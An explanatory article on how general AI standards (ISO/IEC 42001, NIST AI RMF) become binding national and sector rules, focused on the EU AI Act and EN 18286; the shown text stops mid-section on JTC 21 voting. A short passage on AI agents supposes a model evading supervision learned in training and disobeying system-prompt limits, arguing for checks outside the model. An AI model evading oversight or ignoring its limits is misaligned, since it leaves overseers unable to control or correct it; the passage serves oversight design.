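# How General AI Safety Standards Become National and Sector Rules

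## How a general AI standard becomes a rule in one jurisdiction

International standards bodies and national institutes have published several general texts on how organisations should manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. All of these texts are voluntary. A bank or a hospital has a legal duty only when an authority with power over it adopts such a text. The authority usually narrows the text, adds to it or ties it to a law. Regulators, companies and civil society groups all try to influence this step because it determines what firms must do and prove.

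### Standards, regulations and codes of practice

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001. They define a standard as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi cite a looser definition, used by some scholars, that covers rules from any expert body, including business consortia, but they reject it as too broad to be useful.

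A regulation comes from a public authority acting under legal powers, and a firm that breaks it can face a penalty. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules likewise define a "technical regulation" as mandatory and a standard as voluntary. But a government can write its own "standard" and make it binding, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) points out that there is then very little difference between the two.

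A code of practice sets out how a particular group of firms should behave, sometimes including how they should comply with a law. The Group of Seven (G7) leading economies adopted one for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and companies can report voluntarily on how they apply it. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association, counts codes among several useful kinds of "soft law" that people sometimes conflate with standards. In practice, the two differ in procedure, because standards bodies have fixed rules for reaching consensus and for deciding at intervals whether to revise or withdraw a text, whereas whoever convenes a code decides how to draft it. Drafting a code can therefore be much quicker.

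### The texts that authorities start from

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint ISO and IEC committee, drafted the standard, according to the foreword to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). It has the same clause structure as ISO's other management standards, such as those for quality and information security, so a firm that already runs one of those systems can extend it. The main clauses range from leadership and planning to internal audit, and an annex lists controls for the firm to choose from. Independent auditors can certify a firm against the standard. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies classifies it as guidance in its entry *Information technology — Artificial intelligence —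 Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026). That fairly describes its legal standing, although nearly every clause contains the word "shall".

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, gives guidance on how an organisation might manage AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for that purpose. It contains no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation. "Map" means working out the context in which a system will run and whom it could harm. "Measure" means analysing and tracking those risks, with numbers where possible, and "manage" means ranking them and acting on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that NIST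 took a good deal from ISO's existing work on risk and terminology. ISO/IEC 42001 also refers to NIST's account of who does what over the life of an AI system.

The most general text is the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Under these principles, AI should be fair, transparent, robust and accountable, wording broad enough to make wide agreement easy. By the ICC's count in July 2025, the OECD's 38 members, the European Union and nine other countries had signed up to them.

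### One clause, and what a regulator would need in order to enforce it

India's national standards body, the Bureau of Indian Standards, reprinted the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 word for word in *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment, requires a firm to define a process for assessing what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and societies. The firm must consider each system's intended use, foreseeable misuse, setting and the jurisdictions in which it runs, and must document the result.

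Suppose the law simply tells lenders to follow ISO/IEC 42001, and the financial supervisor suspects that a lender's model for sorting loan applications turns down too many older people. The supervisor would first want to know whether the duty covers the model. Under clause 4.3, the lender sets the boundaries of its own management system after considering its circumstances and the expectations of interested parties, and the system might cover only some other department. If the model is covered, the supervisor needs a threshold for how large a gap between age groups is too large, but clause 6.1.1 has the lender set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

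A threshold needs a test, but clause 6.1.2 requires only an assessment process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results" and names no metric, sample size or data set. As evidence, the lender must keep documents, but it may share the impact assessment "where appropriate" with parties that it defines, and its own management approves whatever risk remains after treatment. The supervisor could therefore act against a lender that had no process and no paperwork, but would have almost no basis for acting against one with complete records and a lenient criterion.

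Some rules outside AI contain the detail that a general AI standard leaves out. The US federal standard for child car seats is over 18,000 words long and, as the Ada Lovelace Institute found, even specifies the temperature at which laboratories must wash the test dummies' clothes (between 71 and 82 °C). Fairness is harder to specify, but the institute mentions a precedent in the four-fifths rule, which US agencies use as a rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants has a ratio of 0.7 and fails. The rule is crude and people have criticised it for decades, but an inspector can apply it quickly.

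A legislator can also supply only some parts of a rule. One example is New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, described in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). The law bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. This defines the rule's scope and the evidence required, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

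ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately vague. Its introduction states that it avoids specific guidance on management processes, and its definition of an organisation includes both sole traders and public authorities. An acceptable error rate for loan decisions would be no use to a hospital, and the national bodies would probably never have agreed on one. ISO and IEC have since added detail in separate documents. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) gives guidance on the assessments that clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires. Because this is only guidance, a regulator that wanted a threshold would still have to set one.

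Roberts and Ziosi think this will stay true of AI for some time. They interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with AI standards, taking fairness in large language models as their case. They argue that technical standards are the lowest and most detailed layer of governance for most products, but that standards for advanced AI still need technical specifications beneath them. They would have newer, faster institutions write those specifications and keep ISO and IEC for well-established problems. The interviews cannot show how common any view is, because the researchers chose people for variety and studied only one issue, but the clauses above support the claim about layers.

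### Ways of adapting a text, and their legal effect

The simplest course is to publish the international standard as a national one. ISO/IEC Guide 21, *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), classifies adoptions by how closely they match the original. An *identical* adoption keeps the technical content and structure, and allows only small editorial changes such as correcting misprints, replacing a decimal comma with a point, or adding notes that alter no provision. The test is the guide's "vice versa principle", under which anything that complies with either text also complies with the other. A national body can reprint the text, translate it, or issue a notice giving the international standard national status.

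India made only minimal changes when it adopted the standard in July 2024. It added a national foreword that explains the decimal comma and specifies that "International Standard" should be read as "Indian Standard". The foreword also replaces the reference to ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary standard with a reference to the Indian edition of the same document. Under Guide 21, the whole adoption would have counted as modified if the Indian vocabulary had differed from the original. Identical adoption has little legal effect. The text becomes the country's official standard on the subject, but firms don't have to follow it.

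A *modified* adoption contains technical changes, which the national body must identify and explain. It may drop or tighten some of the international requirements, replace part of the text, or offer an alternative of equal status. The vice versa principle no longer holds, so a firm with a certificate for the international version cannot assume that it satisfies the national one. Guide 21 argues for marking every change openly, because people keep asking whether they still need a visible change and tend to remove it, but a hidden one can remain after the reason for it has gone. A modified adoption is as voluntary as an identical one until a law refers to it.

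If a national body changes the content and structure without identifying the changes, or keeps only a small part of the original, Guide 21 classifies the result as *not equivalent* and does not count it as an adoption. The result is in effect a new national text, and its standing depends entirely on who issues it and under what powers.

A standard usually gains legal force through *citation in law*, where a legislature or regulator names it in a binding rule. Guide 21 expressly excludes the use of standards in technical regulations from its scope. Citation can make the standard compulsory, or it can make compliance sufficient but not necessary, so that a firm may follow the standard or prove in some other way that it meets the law. European law mostly takes the second approach with its "harmonised standards", which European bodies write at the European Commission's request. A firm that follows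 one gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The effect of citing a standard in law depends largely on whether the citation is dated. If a statute names the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, a later revision does not change the law until the legislator amends the statute. The US workplace safety agency, which often cites standards from the American National Standards Institute, has to keep updating its references for this reason. An undated citation avoids these updates, but it lets a private organisation change what the law requires. Citing a standard can also leave people paying to read their own legal duties. ISO sells ISO/IEC 42005 for 181 Swiss francs, and standards tend to refer to other standards that also cost money.

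A *safe harbour* gives a firm that follows a named standard a defence in court or a presumption in its favour. Several US states have included safe harbours in their AI laws. Only a lawmaker can grant such protection. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the British edition of ISO/IEC 42005, warns on its cover that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". Compliance with a recognised standard can still give a firm weaker protection without a statute, because a court may take it as a sign that the firm behaved reasonably. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this with medical malpractice trials, where expert witnesses help to establish what reasonable conduct was and a written standard does not settle the question.

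Other methods add detail without adding law. A *profile* selects parts of a general framework and works them out for one sector or use. NIST designed the AI RMF with profiles in mind. It lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI but prescribes no particular evaluation, because the right one depends on context. A profile has no legal force until a supervisor starts asking for it during inspections or a customer writes it into a contract. A *crosswalk* is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another, so that a firm can reuse its work. It has no legal effect either. A crosswalk might pair NIST's "map" function with clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 because both concern harm to people, but an auditor for one would not necessarily accept a file prepared for the other.

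Finally, an authority can bring firms and other parties together to negotiate a *code*. Signing is usually voluntary, and its legal effect depends on what the underlying statute offers signatories. The EU commissioned a code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The ICC describes the code as a bridge until formal standards are ready.

### The trade rule that favours international texts

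The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits governments' choice among these methods. Under Article 2.4, when a country needs a technical regulation and relevant international standards exist or are nearly complete, members "shall use them, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis" for the regulation. Roberts and Ziosi write that the Agreement encourages countries to do this, but the wording is stronger than that. Article 2.5 adds an incentive, because a regulation that pursues a recognised aim such as safety and accords with international standards is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Annex 3 places a similar duty to use international standards on national bodies that write voluntary standards.

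The exception in Article 2.4 is wide. A country may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving its legitimate objectives, which include national security and the protection of health, safety and the environment. Wijkstrom and McDaniels (2013), writing as WTO staff, traced the friction between the duty to use international standards and the freedom to choose a standard through committee work, negotiations and formal disputes. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the exceptions lead to divergence in practice.

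The leading dispute was over which fish could be sold as "sardines". European rules reserved the name for one species, Peru exported another, and an international food standard, Codex Stan 94, allowed both to carry it. According to InforMEA, a portal on environmental law, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a document can count as a standard under the Agreement even if the body behind it did not adopt it by consensus. The Appellate Body also reversed the lower panel on the burden of proof, ruling that Peru, as the complainant, had to show that the international standard was effective and appropriate, rather than Europe having to show that it was not.

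Peru won anyway, but the burden of proof matters for AI. A country challenging a national AI rule for ignoring ISO/IEC 42001 would have to show that the standard achieves the rule's aim. That would be hard if the aim is to protect loan applicants and the standard lets each lender set its own risk criteria. The EU, which declined to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management duties in its AI law, would have a respectable defence. It is also uncertain how much AI regulation the Agreement covers, because it applies to products and their related processes, and a good deal of AI regulation concerns services or the internal organisation of firms.

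The Agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it agreed on six principles for developing such standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* lists them as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a development dimension, which concerns poorer countries' ability to take part. JTC 1, the parent committee of the AI drafters, says ISO and IEC's procedural rules safeguard all six. Weiss (2016) concludes that whether a standard is international depends on the process that produced it rather than the name of the body. On that reading, the NIST AI RMF has a weak claim to being an international standard, however many countries borrow from it, because a single government's agency wrote it, so a country that ignores it runs little risk under Article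 2.4.

The WTO's transparency principle is quite demanding. It calls for interested parties in every WTO member to have easy access to all essential information about proposed standards and adequate time to comment in writing, according to the text that SAC/TC 265's *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?* reprints in English and Chinese. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that drafts are usually not public and that outsiders find the work opaque. Standards bodies can reply that anyone may comment through their national member, which is true but only helps people who know that the national member exists.

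### Who gives the text its effect

An endorsement body gives a standard or code official status in a jurisdiction or sector by approving it. It need not have written the text. SC 42 drafted ISO/IEC 42001 at international level. For India's edition, an Indian committee on AI recommended adoption, the Electronics and Information Technology Division Council approved it, and the Bureau of Indian Standards published it. Elsewhere the endorsement body may be a minister, a financial supervisor, a legislature or, for European harmonised standards, the European Commission.

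A standard can need approval from more than one body before it becomes compulsory. The Bureau of Indian Standards approved ISO/IEC 42001 as an Indian Standard, but a regulator with authority over banks, for example, would also have to act before Indian banks were required to follow it.

Once a standard has been written, a certifier can audit an organisation against it and issue a certificate if the organisation conforms. An accreditor checks whether the certifier's auditors are competent and independent enough for their certificates to be trusted. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone, so "ISO-certified" means only that some certifier, accredited or not, found that the organisation conformed. One organisation can hold several of these roles. BSI is Britain's national standards body and also sells certification, and NIST both wrote and published its own framework. It helps to know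 who holds each role, because a certificate carries legal weight only if an endorsing authority has decided that it should.

### Three tests of legitimacy

When a private committee's text shapes what the law requires, people may reasonably ask why they should accept it. Political theorists have asked a similar question about the European Union, where officials and experts make many decisions that voters never see. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two grounds for accepting a collective decision. *Input* legitimacy depends on whether the decision reflects the will of the people it binds, and so, in practice, on who is represented. *Output* legitimacy depends on whether the decision solves the problem and serves the common good. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added *throughput* legitimacy, which depends on whether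 the procedure between input and output is open, accountable and fair to those who take part.

AI standards start at a disadvantage on representation because membership fees and a shortage of technical experts outside industry keep many groups away. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that an industry-led process has the right incentives or understanding for value judgements, such as how representative a data set must be. The ICC worries instead that some participants use the drafting process to pursue public policy or trade interests, which it calls "policy-driven standard setting" and lists among the causes of overlapping standards. At least some of those participants are doing what representatives should do under Scharpf's first test. The organisations' underlying disagreement is about whether an AI standard is a technical or a political document, and the answer probably varies from clause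 to clause.

On paper, procedure is the greatest strength of formal standards bodies, because they have consensus rules and national votes. But they keep drafts closed and charge for access to their standards, which are procedural weaknesses. NIST held several rounds of open calls for input while it developed the AI RMF, and the framework is free to read.

There is little evidence on whether the standards work. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that few firms adopt international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 a partial exception. Roberts and Ziosi also found no public data on which firms use which standards. Adoption is a poor measure of results anyway, since a firm can hold a certificate and still treat loan applicants badly.

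The tests can conflict. Including more groups takes time, and a standard published after the technology has changed fails the output test. Strength on one of Scharpf's two grounds can partly make up for weakness on the other, so people may accept a body they did not choose if it solves their problem. Schmidt argued that good procedure, by contrast, cannot make up for missing representation or poor results, though a secretive or biased procedure can discredit a decision that would otherwise pass both of Scharpf's tests.

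## The EU rejects ISO/IEC 42001 and writes its own quality management standard

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex I of the Act covers AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider, normally the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, to run a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act.

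The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17, although it was finished, certifiable and international. The European standards bodies instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286, which gained legal effect in October 2026.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allowed the European standards bodies to build on ISO and IEC texts, in whole or in part, if those texts were consistent with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations. ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet this condition. In its published answers on AI standards, the Commission acknowledges that the standard helps a firm set up a management system, but finds that its goals and definitions do not match the system the Act requires. The Commission's AI Office had indicated this in May 2024, according to the standards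 specialist Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ most clearly in how they define "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative according to a note in the standard. Article 3 of the Act defines it as the probability that harm will occur, combined with the severity of that harm. If a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, uncertainty about whether employers will buy it is a risk in the ISO sense but not under the Act, and so is the chance that it sells better than planned. The chance that the program wrongly rejects disabled applicants is a risk under both.

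*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the same point about international AI standards in general: they tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) draw a sharper contrast in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, where they write that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation and Article 17 concerns risk to people outside it. This slightly overstates the difference, because the impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 does cover individuals and societies, although the firm still decides how much harm to accept.

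The two management systems also have different purposes. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation, but the Act is product safety law, so each AI system on the market has to comply. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation by staff of the British standards body BSI, trace the difference to the meaning of "quality". In ISO's general vocabulary, quality is the degree to which a product fulfils the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286, it means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the European definition, a hiring tool that unlawfully screens out older people would be of poor quality even if the employer using it were satisfied.

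ISO/IEC 42001 also lets providers choose from a list of controls. Smith explains that a harmonised standard cannot allow this, because a provider could then opt out of something the law requires. According to Naderi and colleagues' comparison, ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent for three things that Article 17 requires: a strategy for regulatory compliance, the reporting of serious incidents, and procedures for communicating with authorities.

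The Joint Research Centre still thought some technical and organisational clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 were worth referring to, and the European draft included an annex that matches its own clauses to ISO's.

### From the first request to the Official Journal

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and for electrotechnical subjects. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, so the Commission based the request on its own proposal. It asked for standards on ten subjects, including quality management, by April 2025. In September 2024 the two bodies warned the Commission of significant delays, and they did not approve the project that became EN 18286 until October 2024.

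In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one based on the final Act. The new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, was unrealistic, but the technical conditions mattered more. Each standard had to include tests and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable, avoid contradicting the Act's definitions, and carry an annex, known as Annex Z, showing which clauses support which legal requirements and which relevant requirements the standard leaves out.

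JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, held a 12-week public enquiry on its draft from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, during which national standards bodies could vote and comment. Seventeen partner organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment, and the consumer organisation ANEC took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists members from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. All of these members must adopt a finished European standard as a national standard without changing it.

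CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard still had no legal effect at the end of that month, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it "changes everything". Commission officials had observed committee meetings, but the Commission still had to assess the text against the Act. On 14 October 2026 it published Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which created the presumption of conformity by citing EN 18286:2026 in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

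It took almost 38 months to get from the first request to adoption. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites a CEN median of 28.5 months for standards that the Commission requests. The overrun is not very surprising, since the Act changed during the drafting and no earlier European product standard had to deal with fundamental rights to this extent. It still disrupted the law's timetable.

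### A certified maker of CV-screening software

Suppose a firm with 60 employees already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software is high-risk because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, screening applicants falls under Annex III however the firm describes its technology.

The firm can reuse much of its existing work. Naderi and colleagues, who worked from the draft, rate the overlap high for management responsibility, planning, staff competence, document control and performance reviews, and lowest for controls on the product. The table applies their comparison to the CV software.

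| Subject | What the ISO/IEC 42001 system already supplies | What EN 18286 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, roles, training, records, reviews | Nearly everything | A scope drawn around named AI systems |
| Compliance strategy | Nothing | A list of the legal requirements for the CV software and a chosen way to meet each one |
| Design and testing | General processes, with a choice of controls | Requirements, verification and validation for the CV software itself |
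| Data | Controls that the firm may select | Compulsory procedures for collecting, labelling and storing CV data |
| Monitoring after sale | Reviews of the organisation's own performance | Monitoring of the software in employers' hands |
| Serious incidents and contact with authorities | Nothing | Reporting and communication procedures |

The firm keeps its training records and audit calendar, and builds a file of evidence for the product. If the software starts ranking applicants differently when a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the firm might notice at the next management review under the ISO system, whereas EN 18286 requires a procedure for monitoring the software in use. The draft also has an annex on consulting affected people, who here would include job applicants, about fundamental rights, but the annex is informative and creates no obligation.

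This firm does not need a third-party assessment. Smith notes that providers of most high-risk systems may assess themselves, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, supports this. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently cover only biometric systems. Naderi and colleagues are therefore wrong about this firm when they say that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment, a service that BSI sells. The amendment also extends to all small and medium-sized enterprises a simplified form of quality management that the Act had reserved for the very smallest, so a firm of 60 people may not need everything in EN 18286.

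If the firm does follow the standard, the presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the authority. An authority that doubts the firm's quality management has to show where it fails. It can still overturn the presumption with good evidence.

It is also narrow. Annex ZA, the standard's own version of the Annex Z that the Commission demanded, ties EN 18286 to Article 17, and a clause that merely refers the reader to another standard cannot claim to cover what that other standard covers. The remaining requirements are the ones an applicant would care about most:

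- whether the firm has found and reduced the risks to applicants (Article 9)
- whether its training data represent them properly (Article 10)
- whether a recruiter can understand and override the ranking (Articles 13 and 14)
- whether the ranking is accurate (Article 15).

An inspector who finds that the software marks down older applicants can pursue the firm on these points even if its quality management is flawless.

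There is also some doubt about whether EN 18286 confers the presumption for Article 17. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and Smith wrote during the enquiry only that the standard would "hopefully" confer one for Article 17. The Commission has signalled that it considers the standard fit for that purpose by citing it, but the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

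### The objection from industry

Companies that sell AI in several regions would have preferred one standard. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked the Commission in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* to rely on existing industry practices wherever possible, partly to avoid inconsistencies. In the CV example, the firm's customers in Singapore or Canada may want the ISO certificate, while its European business calls for EN 18286, so the firm now pays to maintain both.

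The European standard also only partly suits providers whose systems are not high-risk under EU law. Naderi and colleagues judged about 47% of its clauses fully usable for these providers and 37% usable with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so lose their content because they exist only to serve the Act. These figures are BSI's own estimate, and other assessors might classify the clauses differently. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where Nannini and colleagues found three overlapping texts, one from ISO and IEC and two from different European bodies, but no published table that maps them to each other. A firm that follows more than one has to work out the correspondence itself.

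Certifying an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that its product is safe, which is what the Act requires. Accepting the certificate under Article 17 would have given firms legal protection without that evidence.

This is a good argument against ISO/IEC 42001 but a weaker one for EN 18286, which is also a management standard. A firm could follow EN 18286 and still sell a bad product. It adds a duty to assemble evidence about each system, but most of the criteria for judging that evidence have to come from other standards.

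It might have been less work to adopt a modified version of ISO/IEC 42001 with the missing duties added. Nannini and colleagues doubt that an annex could have reconciled the two texts, because firms are accountable to different people under each. They are probably right about the core of the standard. The case for separate wording is much weaker for the chapters on training, records and reviews, which overlap heavily.

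Europe still works with ISO and IEC on AI standards. Kilian and colleagues found in early 2025 that roughly two thirds of JTC 21's projects drew on international standards or were joint work with ISO and IEC. A separate dispute over copyright has strained that cooperation. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the campaigner Carl Malamud's organisation, that the public must have free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. ISO and IEC, which get part of their income from selling standards, sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright. Kilian and colleagues warn that, depending on the outcome, European committees could lose ISO and IEC's contributions.

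### The standards that are still missing

EN 18286 was meant to sit at the centre of a set. The other main drafts are:

- prEN 18228, on risk management
- prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight
- prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness
- prEN 18282, on cybersecurity
- prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets
- prEN 18283, on bias.

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. None of the six had reached public enquiry in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, and large parts of the dataset standard were still under development. The committee was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk management draft alone. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish by the last quarter of 2026, using a shortened procedure for the most delayed texts. In late July 2026 they still described EN 18286 as the first standard to appear in support of the Act.

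The gaps matter because the standards depend on one another. Under EN 18286, the CV firm must choose how to meet each requirement in the Act. For Article 9, the natural choice would be the risk management standard. Until the Commission cites such a standard, the firm has to devise its own method and defend it to the authority without any presumption that it complies. The dataset standard will probably refer to the one on bias, so a firm would need both.

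Even the full set of standards may not contain the numbers a regulator wants. The Joint Research Centre expects that standards cannot prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. They should instead specify how a provider selects a metric, justifies a threshold and documents the result. For the CV software, that would be a real improvement on ISO/IEC 42001 because an inspector could reject a badly justified threshold, but there would still be no fixed pass mark like the four-fifths rule.

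### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions using outside tools, such as a calendar or an email account, with little human involvement. If the CV firm turned its program into an agent, the agent might read applications, rank the candidates, question them by chat, book interviews and send the rejections. The Act covers agents without naming them, because it regulates AI systems whatever their design. Nannini and colleagues compared the Act's requirements with the January 2026 drafts and identified several places where the requirements are hard to apply to agents.

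One is security. A provider might tell an agent in its system prompt never to delete files. The paper argues that this is not a security control, since the model may not obey. The provider has to limit what the agent can do in the software that connects the model to its tools, so that an agent that summarises emails can read the inbox but cannot send or delete anything. The drafters of the cybersecurity standard had this kind of problem in mind, but the main surveys of attacks on agents came out too late to inform their drafts.

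Human oversight raises a similar difficulty. Developers often train models by rewarding good results, and a model that was rewarded in training while evading supervision may evade it again in use. Instructions alone will not reliably prevent that, so the checks have to be outside the model. Checks can also come too late, since a recruiter who reviews the agent's decisions every Friday cannot recall a rejection sent on Monday. If such mistakes would leave an unacceptable risk, the recruiter has to be able to step in before the agent acts.

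The hardest problem is that systems can change after they are sold. The Act treats a "substantial modification" differently from adaptation that the provider foresaw and assessed, but the two can be hard to tell apart in an agent that accumulates memory and adjusts its plans. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. If so, finishing the late standards sooner would not remove the obstacle, because it also lies in the law's requirements.

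Apart from EN 18286, the drafts were confidential, so the paper infers much of their required content from the wording of the Act. The final texts may address agents better than this inference suggests. As of early 2026, the AI Office had also issued no guidance specifically on agents.

### Too little time, and a postponement

The Act originally applied its Annex III duties from August 2026. In early 2025, Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how this would affect them. The main finding was that firms would have about six months between the publication of the standards and the deadline, but needed at least twelve. JTC 21 was planning about 35 standards, and *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI site that summarises the study, gives a range of 6 to 12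 months for implementing a single one.

The study also reports high annual compliance costs and duplication between the AI Act and sector rules. Just buying a set of 35 standards, at the typical price of €100 to €300 each, would cost a firm between €3,500 and €10,500. These findings come from interested parties. The companies had reason to want a later deadline, and Kilian runs a business that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association. But anyone could check the complaint about time by comparing the committee's schedule with the date in the Act.

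The European Parliament and Council came to agree, and in July 2026 they moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI in Annex I products to 2 August 2028, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. They said that standards, common specifications and guidance had arrived late and that national authorities had been slow to be set up. The change gave Annex III providers 16 more months and Annex I providers 12, compared with the 24 Bitkom had asked for.

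The new date works well enough for EN 18286. Firms have had the cited text since 14 October 2026, which gives them thirteen and a half months. Any other standard that the Commission cites after 2 December 2026 will leave Annex III providers less than the twelve months that Kilian and colleagues considered the minimum.

Some products will be exempt for longer. The amendment clarifies that the Act's grace period lets a provider keep selling a type and model of high-risk system without new duties if it lawfully put that type and model on the market before the deadline and does not significantly change the design. The CV firm could release its software in November 2027 and keep selling that version. This is reasonable for existing products, but it rewards firms for leaving old designs alone, including some that most need improvement.

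The Commission could also fill the gap itself by adopting "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. These are technical rules that carry a presumption of conformity, much as a cited standard does. One ground for adopting them is that the standards bodies have missed their deadline, and they missed the August 2025 deadline for every main standard. But as Kilian and colleagues explain, the Commission cannot use this power if it expects a harmonised standard to appear before it could finish adopting the specifications. Because the drafts are always some months from completion, this condition keeps giving the Commission a reason to wait.

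The Commission had produced no common specifications by July 2026, when the legislators listed their absence among the grounds for delay. To write them, it would have had to find technical staff who could settle in months what hundreds of experts had not settled in years, and the result might have conflicted with the standards once those were finished. However, the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, and for any standard still unfinished by then, it will have to extend the request, issue another or write the rules itself.

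## Who writes the EU's AI standards: the Ombudsman's inquiry

When the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, a private committee's text became part of EU law. The committee, JTC 21, keeps its minutes confidential and does not publish a list of its experts or their employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence on EU policy, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In November 2026 she found no maladministration, but she urged the Commission to get the standards bodies to be more open.

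### How JTC 21 drafts and votes

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Only the national standards bodies of 34 countries can vote in it, so companies and campaign groups have no vote. People take part through their own country's body, which appoints experts and settles the national position. The European Commission calls this the "national delegation principle".

The experts write the standards in five working groups. One coordinates the whole set, and the other four cover operational matters (including risk and quality management), engineering (datasets and bias), trustworthiness (such as human oversight and accuracy) and cybersecurity. An editor circulates a draft, the experts comment, and the editor proposes an answer to each comment. Anyone dissatisfied can ask for reconsideration, and the group discusses the request at a meeting. The groups work by consensus, which in standards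 work means that no important interest still opposes the text on a point of substance, even if support is not unanimous.

The draft then goes to public enquiry. To pass, it needs votes from enough national members, who must together represent enough of the population. A second, formal vote and ratification normally follow.

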